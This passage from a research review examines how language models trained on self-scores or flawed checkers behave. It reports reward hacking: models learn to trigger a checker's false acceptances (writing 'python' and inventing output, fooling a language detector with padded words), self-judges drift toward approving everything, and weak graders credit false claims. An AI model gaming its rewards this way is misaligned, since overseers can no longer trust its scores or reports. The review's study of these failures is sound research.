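The wrong labels systematically favour traces ending in "0". Such a trace is chosen about 2,250 times on corrupted problems. On problems with true answers, it is rejected only when the random draw picks it, which would be perhaps 300 times in the sixteen-sample run. Although only 15% of all labels are wrong, nearly nine in ten would wrongly favour the "0" trace among pairs in which one trace ends in "0". The margin formula therefore predicts that the model will learn to prefer "0".

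Accuracy did not change as the match rates would suggest. Over four rounds, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.0% to 12.7% with two samples. With sixteen, it started at 19.5%, peaked at 20.8% and ended at 19.1%. Rao and colleagues attribute the two-sample result to a shortage of useful pairs, since that run had about 3,400 correctly labelled pairs and the sixteen-sample run had 12,600. That may be part of the reason, but their own method, in which the model rewrites its failed solutions after seeing the answer, improved from 18.3% to 20.4% with only about 4,900 correctly labelled pairs. Neither the share of wrong labels nor the number of correct ones explains all three results.

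More attempts also produce more flawed solutions when the answer key is correct. Among solutions that passed the automatic check, human experts judged 28% wrong on problems where two attempts were enough to get both a pass and a fail, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models used as judges put the last figure at 24% and 13%, so a model scoring its own solutions would probably accept many of the flawed ones. Both traces in a resulting pair may be unsound, in which case the label rewards a right answer but provides no useful information about the reasoning.

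### Training a model to retract a wrong step

The methods described so far teach a model to avoid a bad step, but not how to correct one it has already written. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, from August 2026, uses DPO to teach both. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one, given a correct partial solution. The second stage adds the wrong step to the partial solution, and the model learns to prefer text that points out the mistake and gives the corrected step over text that continues from the error.

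The wrong step is part of the context that both responses in a pair share, so it cancels in the margin and the label applies only to the response that follows it. The 8,416 pairs for the second stage come from an existing set of step labels, not from the model's own scores. A variant adds GPT-4o's explanations of the mistakes.

Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the first stage alone raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. Both stages together raised it by 1.1 and 0.7 points, and adding the explanations increased the gains to 1.4 and 0.9. The second stage added little on MATH, and some of its effect may come from four more passes of training. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 33% of its wrong steps, or 36% with the explanations. With two earlier methods, it flagged 50% and 55% but was less accurate, which suggests that they also led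 it to revise correct work.

The second stage doesn't guard against that. Every partial solution in it ends with a wrong step, so no pair penalises the model for announcing a mistake where there is none. If the model's own scores were used to choose which steps to correct, each correct step it wrongly rejected would add a pair that teaches it to retract sound reasoning. Theron's experiments showed that doubting a sound step can do a lot of harm.

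## Experiments that put known errors into the scores

Accuracy can fall during ordinary self-rewarding for several reasons. The judge may have got worse, DPO may have made the chosen solutions less probable, or the model's outputs may have become less varied, which happened in Strozzi's runs even with an exact checker. Scoring errors also tend to cluster on the hardest problems, so their effect is hard to separate from that of difficulty. To isolate the effect of scoring errors, researchers take an exact checker, corrupt its verdicts by a known rule, and train otherwise identical models on the clean and corrupted scores. If the resulting models differ by more than repeated runs do, the corruption is the cause. The researchers can also use the exact checker to track true quality throughout training.

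### Noise, coupling and skew

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define three measures of what is wrong with a set of rewards. For $G$ rollouts on one problem, let $r_i$ be the reward that training uses and $r_i^*$ the reward that an exact checker would give. Reward noise is the average size of the error:

$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-r_i^*|.$$

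Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the model's own answers. If $\tilde r_i$ is the reward that rollout $i$ would get from those answers alone, then

$$\text{coupling}=1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-\tilde r_i|.$$

Majority voting has a coupling of 1 by definition. This does no harm when the majority is right, because an exact checker would give the same rewards. Tan and colleagues therefore report coupling separately for right and wrong majorities.

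Skew compares the total under-reward $U$ with the total over-reward $O$:

$$\text{skew}=\frac{U}{O}-\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts that are right. The term $p/(1-p)$ is the ratio one would expect if right and wrong rollouts had the same error rate. A negative skew means that the errors lean toward over-reward.

Suppose six of ten rollouts give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer and one gives another wrong answer. Under frequency rewards, a softer version of majority voting, each rollout's reward is the share of rollouts that gave the same answer.

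| Rollouts | Exact reward | Majority vote | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with the common wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 with the right answer | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 with another wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Noise | | 0.9 | 0.58 |

The frequency figure is (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1)/10, or 0.58. This is about a third lower than the majority-voting figure, but the push toward the common wrong answer is almost as strong. Each of the six rollouts with that answer gets an advantage (its reward as normalised by GRPO) of 0.82 with majority voting and 0.78 with frequency rewards. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, average accuracy was 27.1% with frequency rewards and 33.0% with majority voting.

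Skew is also easy to misread. With majority voting, the example has twice as much over-reward as under-reward, yet its skew is slightly positive (0.5 − 0.43) because all three correct rollouts got the wrong reward, compared with six of the seven incorrect ones. If a problem has no correct rollouts, its skew is zero however much over-reward there is.

### Changing one factor at a time

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems to separate the three factors. They started with exact rewards, then flipped some at random to set the noise, flipped right and wrong verdicts at different rates to set the skew, and tied rewards to the model's current predictions to set the coupling.

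More noise lowered the model's final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At a fixed noise level, the model ended up more accurate when the errors leaned toward under-reward. Tan and colleagues explain that under-reward weakens the push toward correct outputs, while over-reward pushes the model toward incorrect ones.

Holding the overall noise rate constant may have favoured under-reward in the comparison. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and 10% of all rollouts get the wrong reward. If these errors are all false acceptances, the checker accepts half of the wrong rollouts. If they are all false rejections, it rejects one in eight of the right rollouts. The same amount of noise therefore produces a much higher error rate among wrong rollouts than among right ones. Below 50% accuracy the comparison reverses, so part of the result may depend on how accurate the model was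 for most of the run.

Coupling strengthened updates toward the majority answer, which raised final accuracy when that answer was right and reinforced the mistake when it was wrong. Confident mistakes are the harmful case. When the majority is wrong, majority voting mislabels every rollout that gave either the majority answer or the right one, so the noise is the combined share of those rollouts. It reaches 1 once the model stops giving other wrong answers.

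Tan and colleagues also trained the model on actual self-scores. The scores became noisier during training, and the errors were increasingly over-rewards, so the team proposes scoring with several models at once. Rewards from a judge followed the model's own answers less closely overall, but could still follow them closely on wrong rollouts. These observations come from ordinary training runs, so they don't isolate a cause the way inserting known errors does.

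### An exact score for reasons

Most experiments that insert errors put them in the verdicts on final answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, from November 2026, puts them in the scores for the reasons a model gives. The model explains why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Ten features describe each action, including the tool, the user's role and the target domain, and the first matching rule determines the decision. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can compute the decision for every one.

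The program uses these decisions to find the true reasons. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Ten features form 1,024 possible sets, few enough to check them all.

An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Its recall is the share of features it cites from the minimal reason it covers most completely. The exact score is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision. For example, suppose a rule blocks an action for sending secret data to an outside address, and the only minimal reason consists of two features, the secret data and the outside address. An explanation that cites only those two features scores 1. One that also cites six irrelevant features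 has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.4.

The study then used seven flawed scorers, each made by changing one part of this calculation. Selection error is the probability that a scorer gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. The model's initial true score was 0.731, and each run lasted 150 steps. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

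| Scorer | Flaw | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | ignores needless reasons | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | ignores needless reasons | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy reading | misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
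| Outdated rules | lacks one rule | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | a model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency scorer checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so the scorer does not penalize unnecessary ones. In one run, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. In the other run, that average rose from 5.1 to 8.6. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. Exact scoring raised the true score to 0.871 on average, so using the sufficiency scorer instead lowered the final true score by about 0.2, much more than the drop during the run.

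Outcome-only scoring failed because nearly every rollout stated the right decision and got full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. With noisy reading, the final score fell as the noise increased, from 0.821 at 5% noise to 0.641 at 30%. These rates apply to each feature separately, so at 15% the scorer misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. This is far more noise than flipping 15% of verdicts.

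### Harmless flaws and failed replications

Scoring with outdated rules did no measurable harm, even though the scores were much too low. At the end of training, they were 0.62 and 0.46 in the two runs, while the true scores on test cases were 0.875 and 0.840. The scorer still ranked explanations nearly correctly, so the low scores barely affected GRPO. Scoring in coarse categories was nearly harmless too, although one of the two runs ended 0.065 below the average for exact scoring, just outside the 0.05 margin set for a harmless flaw. Scoring with the language model, Claude Haiku, also did no measurable harm, but that result comes from a single run.

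In these runs, lenient scorers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of ranking error, but the total damage could still be similar. Noisy reading at 30%, which counts as strict because it lowers scores on average, did about as much total damage as the sufficiency scorer. This noise also adds features that were not cited in the explanation, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effects of false acceptance and false rejection.

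The direction of these results replicated better than their size. The study repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and several training setups. The sufficiency scorer lowered the true score in all ten repetitions, clearly in seven. The drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the first experiment. Differences in the number of trained parameters or the numerical precision didn't explain the smaller drops. Lenient scorers again did more damage per unit of ranking error, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

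No scorer did measurable damage when models trained on 14 real access policies. Real decisions usually depended on only one or two features, so the task was too easy for the model to learn much, even with exact scores. Models trained on synthetic rules were also tested on explaining decisions from real policies. The one that had learned to cite needless reasons scored highest, at 0.779, because its very high recall made up for its precision, which was tied for the lowest. The exact score, which balances precision and recall, could therefore hide the same fault it had exposed on the synthetic rules.

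### Whether false acceptance or false rejection is worse

Researchers disagree about which kind of error does more damage. *TinyV* argues that false rejection deprives training of useful signal. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight rollouts contain a right answer. If the checker rejects 30% of right answers, only 25% of groups contain one that is rewarded. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that 38.5% of the rejected responses in the *TinyV* audit were correct, and that recovering such responses raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. These results show that false rejection does damage, but not that it does more damage than false acceptance.

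Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, directly compared false acceptance with false rejection and concluded that false rejection is worse. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, randomly flipped right and wrong verdicts at rates of up to 50%, and ran each setting once.

The equations they fitted to final accuracy don't support this conclusion. For the larger model, a 30% rate of false acceptance alone raises predicted accuracy by 8.5 points, and the same rate of false rejection raises it by 7.8. These effects are nearly equal, and it is hard to believe that either error helps that much. For the smaller model, false acceptance lowers predicted accuracy by 6.1 points and false rejection by only 2.1, so false acceptance does more harm, the opposite of what they concluded.

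Other experiments with random flips also found false acceptance slightly worse than false rejection. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false rejection and 46.8% with 10% false acceptance. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from coding experiments by Rad and colleagues. These experiments varied the mix of errors while keeping $a-b$, the acceptance rate for right outputs minus that for wrong ones, the same. Accuracy was 20.8% without errors, 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

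The theory of Rad and colleagues may explain this. At a given accuracy, learning speed is proportional to $(a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and the two kinds of error affect $\sigma$ differently. The table shows this for each kind of error alone, at a 30% rate.

| Model's accuracy | $(a-b)/\sigma$, no errors | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
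| 10% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Random false acceptance therefore slows learning more than random false rejection does when the model is usually wrong, and less when it is usually right. This fits the low accuracy in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments. It also fits the equations of Mitsuhashi and colleagues, in which false acceptance was clearly worse only for the smaller, less accurate model. But with one run per setting, that agreement could be a coincidence.

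Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also varied the two error rates, but they explain that their design can't show which error is worse. One random draw decides whether to flip every "right" verdict in a group to "wrong", and another decides whether to flip every "wrong" verdict to "right". If only one of these flips happens, every rollout gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group, so swapping the two rates makes no difference.

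### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

When a checker's errors depend on what the model writes, training teaches the model to avoid text that the checker wrongly rejects and to produce text that it wrongly accepts, so false rejections become rarer and false acceptances more common. Flipping scores at random does not reproduce this important difference.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimal numbers with Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. With exact rewards, both models improved from about 20% to 90%.

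| Inserted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | much slower, but recovers |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | falls to nearly zero |

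When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by inserting repeated English words. A model can't always avoid false rejection. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject.

The two keywords had different effects because the model used them in different kinds of response. It still worked through the sum in responses containing "Certainly", but in responses containing "python" it wrote code and made up the output, so rewarding that word taught it to stop calculating. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that an exact checker would give to responses containing the trigger (here, the keyword). When the conditional advantage was negative, training collapsed if the trigger was common at the start, but a rare trigger became even rarer and did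 little harm.

A checker's overall error rate didn't predict how much harm it did. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm, probably because it trained the model to skew its answers toward that side.

Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to explain the conflicting results. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger make learning stall or collapse. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also describes rewarded false acceptances as attractors, meaning that training draws the model toward them.

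Their account explains why Egashira and colleagues saw collapse while milder random errors did little damage. It doesn't explain why false acceptance was also worse in some experiments with random flips. The model's accuracy explains that result better. Repeatable false acceptances are also not always harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tests that kept accepting the same faulty programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model ended only 0.20 points behind one trained on stricter tests. The study's statistical upper bound on that loss is 0.75 points.

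The model probably found no trick that worked across many problems. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. The tests also accepted fewer wrong programs than it first seemed, since an audit confirmed only 48% of the supposed false acceptances as wrong.

Majority-vote rewards can meet both of Egashira and colleagues' conditions for collapse. In the ten-rollout example, the rewarded wrong answer is already common, at 60% of rollouts, and its average advantage under an exact checker is −0.65. A wrong majority answer usually differs from problem to problem, so it is not a single trick like writing "python". In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, however, the model eventually found a trick that worked everywhere, which was to give the same answer to nearly every problem.

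### Weak judges and graders

Comparing two real judges is a less precise experiment than flipping scores at random, because judges differ in more than their error rates, but their errors are more realistic. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks, using model judges to predict whether programs would pass their tests. The model's best true score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when training used the actual test results. With the smaller judge, the true score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, so the smaller judge's main weakness was probably accepting incorrect work. Each result comes from one run.

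Graders can have the same weakness when they score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

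These shares could have risen without the model making more false claims. If 39 of 100 newly credited criteria are wrong and 61 reflect real improvement, the share of wrong credits is 39%. If real improvements then fall to 21 while wrong credits stay at 39, the share rises to 65%. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, are better evidence of harm. With the weak grader, performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the stronger grader it kept improving.

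A stronger grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original, even when the stronger grader was used in training. The trained model improved mostly in completeness and on criteria for whether something is present, but it got worse in factual accuracy, relevance and conciseness.

A judge's scores can also barely change when most of a model's answers become invalid. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, generated new answers from two coding models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on execution tests and the other on a judge's verdicts. Less than 1% of the models' earlier answers had been invalid Python, but 63% and 67% of the new ones were, mostly because of misplaced closing brackets. Yet the judge still accepted at least one of 32 answers from the judge-trained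 model on 94.0% of problems, down from 96.7%.

The model trained on execution tests broke in the same way, so the failure doesn't show that training on a judge taught the other model to write invalid code. Both models had also worked properly in the earlier run. The saved models or the way they were loaded may have been faulty, but Fetanat could not establish the cause.

The study does show that the score depended little on whether the code was valid. The judge accepted 61% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers, so it nearly always approved at least one of 32 attempts. Fetanat also inserted the error deliberately, adding an extra bracket to between 10% and 60% of the original model's answers. This changed the judge's 32-attempt score by at most 0.24 points.

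### Small models and narrow tasks

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models can respond unusually to bad rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. In another, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% with clean ones, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. An error that seems harmless in a Qwen model may therefore seriously harm another model.

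Experiments on small models may also underestimate the danger of a lenient scorer, because a model can exploit the scorer only if it can produce the errors the scorer accepts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the sufficiency scorer caused little damage (0.02) to a version of Phi-3.5-mini that started with a true score of 0.672. The damage grew to 0.09 when more initial training raised the starting score to 0.764. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, however, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did.

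The tasks limit the conclusions more than the size of the models does. A model can discover a keyword that earns full reward on every arithmetic problem much more easily than a weakness in how a judge reads long proofs, so the speed at which training collapsed after errors were planted is weak evidence about ordinary self-training. None of these experiments corrupted a model's scores for its own reasoning steps. The inserted errors also followed fixed rules, whereas a model that judges itself can develop new errors with every update.

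## Trials of ways to keep self-scores accurate

When a model trains on its own scores, each update changes how it judges as well as how it writes. It can therefore raise its reward either by writing better responses or by approving more of the responses it already writes. Most remedies that researchers have tried work by removing the reward for undeserved approval, and they differ in how much outside information they need.

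### Approving more instead of writing better

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when nothing keeps self-scores accurate. The researchers trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points. DeepSeek-R1 had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. Command R7B answered these questions about its own responses, and its reward was the share of items it approved. A program can check the same kinds of instruction exactly, but the researchers used it only for testing. On IFEval, a test with 541 prompts, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, a failure the researchers call "always-yes collapse".

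To see where the second route to reward comes from, let $\pi_\theta$ be the writer and $R_\theta(y)$ the judge's probability of approving response $y$, with the same weights $\theta$ in both roles. The gradient of the average reward then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big].$$

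The first part makes approved responses more likely, and the second makes the judge approve more of what the model already writes. Both do this whether or not the approval is deserved. A plain GRPO update uses only the first part because it treats each reward as a fixed number. The judge can still become more lenient if training also updates its verdicts, or as a side effect of updates to the writer.

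In another run in the same study, the original model served as a fixed judge, and accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost unchanged from the start. The fixed judge was evidently too weak to improve the writer, but it did no harm. This suggests that the changing judge caused the damage in the other run, although the two runs differ in length and Dash and colleagues don't report how often that judge approved bad responses. Most of the damage probably came before the collapse was complete, since a judge that approves everything gives all responses the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

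Tan and colleagues saw a similar fall in mathematics when they rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a judge's verdicts instead of an answer key. The model's average accuracy dropped from 25.7% to 13.4%. Researchers can't tell from such a drop whether the judge became lenient or the answers became more persuasive. They can find out by rescoring new responses with a frozen copy of the judge, as Zhou did, which takes little compute.

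### Labelled examples, replay and a penalty

Dash and colleagues' remedy adds two terms to the writer's objective:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{writer}}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{judge}}-\lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

The judge term trains the model to give correct verdicts on examples with known labels. It can also use replay, which consists of recent responses that the judge has labelled by voting several times on each checklist item. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as unsatisfied if at most 37.5% are. With three votes, all must be yes for an item to count as satisfied. Replay exposes the judge to the writer's current mistakes, but if the judge consistently overlooks a mistake, more votes won't correct the label.

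The penalty applies to responses that the judge didn't approve in full. For each item in them that received at least one yes vote, it makes a yes less likely, even if yes is correct. If a response satisfies five of six items, the penalty makes five correct verdicts less likely. The penalty also stops applying once the judge approves every item of every response, so it can slow a collapse, but only the labelled examples could reverse one.

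| Training, 100 steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, strong penalty ($\lambda_p=0.5$) | 74.8% |
| The same with a weak penalty ($\lambda_p=0.1$) | 75.6% |
| Replay added, three votes | 76.3% |
| Replay added, eight votes | 77.0% |

The total gain of three points is encouraging, but each row differs from the next by only about four or five prompts, so the ranking of the ingredients is uncertain. All the runs also stopped after 100 steps, while the unprotected model's 19-point loss occurred over 400. They show that self-judging can help early on, but they don't test whether the benefit lasts to step 400. Using the same checklists with a stronger outside judge, GPT-OSS-20B, helped far more, and accuracy reached 82.4% after 200 steps.

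Judging responses item by item also helped, at least with the weaker of two outside judges. GPT-OSS-20B recognised 47.7% of fully correct responses when it judged them whole, and 87.3% of satisfied items when it judged one at a time. Judging a single item is easier, but even at that rate a response with three satisfied items would pass on all three about 67% of the time. The share of failures it spotted changed much less, from 66.2% to 71.7%. Training with its item-by-item verdicts gave 84.2% on IFEval, compared with 80.8% with whole-response verdicts. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, whole-response verdicts did better by 0.6 points.

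### Judging programs in pairs

If an exact checker sets the reward for writing an answer, a lenient judge can't inflate that reward. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to train one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to both write and judge programs. The model writes four programs for each programming problem, and test cases determine which are right. It then reads the programs in pairs and scores each from 1 to 10. Singh and colleagues chose pairs because scores given to programs one at a time tend to bunch at the top of the scale. On one problem, a model gave full marks to 12 of its 16 programs.

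With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the scores for a pair, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. The judge's reward is

$$r=\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbb{1}\{|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\}\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big).$$

According to Singh and colleagues, the cutoff at 0.2 is there because without it the judge learns to give everything a safe score near the middle. The formula only partly explains why. If a program is right with probability $p$, a score of $v$ without the cutoff earns $pv+(1-p)(1-v)$ on average. This is linear in $v$, so a middle score never beats the better of the two extremes. But when $p$ is one half, all scores earn the same, so a judge that can't yet tell right from wrong has no reason to choose an extreme score. The cutoff gives it a reason, but makes its scores less well calibrated. A judge that is 70% sure a program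 is right now earns most by giving it full marks.

Singh and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur when the judge trains on pairs of wrong programs. The writer can drift toward producing empty programs, because they are easy to reject and so earn the shared model more reward for judging. To prevent this, the researchers train the judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program.

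This rule excludes many of the hardest cases. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all four attempts fail 66% of the time, and the judge learns nothing from that problem. The rule also favours lenient judges. On the remaining pairs, giving everything full marks earns at least half of the maximum reward, while rejecting everything earns at most half. The test cases keep this leniency from affecting the writer's reward, but it could matter if the judge later had to work without them.

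After training on pairs, the model chose one of 16 new programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench-v5, and 53.9% of its choices were right, compared with 47.4% for a version trained to score programs one at a time. On another benchmark, CodeContests, its advantage was 7.3 points, but it also wrote better programs there, by about six points on single attempts. Most of the gain on CodeContests may have come from better writing rather than better judging. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on pairs raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Both methods used eight samples per problem, but the model trained on pairs had half as many programs to learn from.

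Singh and colleagues also trained a version of the judge on programs that the original model wrote before training began. This version did worse on all three benchmarks than the judge trained on the writer's latest programs, which suggests that a judge needs to train on new programs as the writer changes.

### Training a model only to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, removed the reward for writing solutions. At each training step, a Qwen2.5 model solves 128 problems eight times each, and its answers are marked against an answer key. The model then reads a selection of these answers and is rewarded for predicting the marks. Half of the selected answers are right and half are wrong, so a model that approves everything gets only half of the possible reward. The selection leaves out problems on which every answer was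 wrong, so the model again does not judge the hardest problems.

The models learned to solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 steps, and average solution length in tokens where Chen and colleagues report it.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
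| 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227) | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 40.3% |

This result is surprising, but the standard of comparison is low, and neither kind of training changed the 1.5B model much. A majority vote of the model's solutions to MATH-500 was right 52.2% of the time before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

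Chen and colleagues think that practice in judging teaches a model to notice its own mistakes while it is still working. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models trained to judge recovered most often. Shorter solutions may also have helped those models. All the models had a limit of 10,240 tokens, and the 7B model trained to solve averaged 6,400 to 7,100 tokens on the two AIME tests, so some of its solutions probably reached the limit before they were finished.

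Judging also improved, though by less in the larger models. On solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the 1.5B model and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the 7B model. Training to solve had already brought the 7B model to 68.8%. These are raw accuracies on another model's work, so they are weak evidence about self-scores. Chen and colleagues also tracked the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers during training, which became much more accurate when it trained to judge but hardly improved when it trained to solve.

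The better verdicts helped the 1.5B model choose answers. Combining them with a majority vote raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of the model trained to solve problems from 54.2% to 53.0%.

### A self-score in one extra token

Writing out a verdict on every solution is expensive. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, get a self-score from a single token at the end. They pick a token $z$ that the model never uses, such as a marker reserved for images, and read off the probability that it comes next after a finished solution $y$ to problem $x$. The self-score is

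$$r_s=\beta_v\big(\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)-c\big),$$

where $c$ is the average log-probability of that token in the original model. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key continues as usual, with an added loss of $(r_s-r)^2$, where $r$ is 1 if the key confirms the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

For Qwen2.5-7B, $c$ is −23 and $\beta_v$ is 0.1, so training moves the token's log-probability toward −13 after a right solution and −23 after a wrong one. These correspond to probabilities of about two in a million and one in ten billion. The token's probability can therefore encode the score while staying far too low to affect the text.

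The formula comes from the same identity as DPO, applied to a judge whose whole verdict is one token. DPO needs the term $Z$ to cancel between two responses, but here $Z$ is almost exactly 1. The token's probability is about $e^{-23}$, and with $\beta_v = 0.1$ the reward multiplies it by at most $e^{1/\beta_v} = e^{10}$, so it contributes at most about $e^{-13}$ to $Z$. The approximation needs a reasonably large $\beta_v$, because at 0.04 the factor would be $e^{25}$ and $Z$ would no longer be close to 1.

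Yang and colleagues tested the self-scores on each model's own new solutions to benchmark problems. Across three models, the average F1 score was between 72.5 and 79.6. After ordinary GRPO, the same models scored between 38.8 and 51.0 when prompted for a verdict. A large gap is expected, because ordinary GRPO doesn't train models to judge solutions. A fairer test used a separate scorer, built from the same starting model and trained on 500,000 of the final model's solutions. On one model's solutions, the separate scorer reached 78.9, compared with 77.6 for the model's own self-scores. When both had learned from an answer key, the model was at little or no disadvantage in scoring its own work.

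The self-score estimates only whether the final answer is right, not whether the reasoning is sound. It also tends to be higher for shorter solutions, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between score and length among the solutions to one problem. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so length is a useful clue while the answer key determines the reward, but a model rewarded only for its self-score could raise that score by writing shorter solutions.

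In these experiments, the self-score made up only a tenth of the writer's training signal, and the rest came from the answer key. Including the self-score changed average accuracy by 0.4, 1.6 and 0.1 points for the three models. In the paper's first version, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on general reasoning questions outside mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model checking the answers. The F1 score stayed between 65 and 70 during training, and adding the self-score to the reward lowered performance, so they left it out. They suspect that the model reasons less well outside mathematics and that the small checker's mistakes had passed into the self-scores.

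### A proof judge and a checker for its reports

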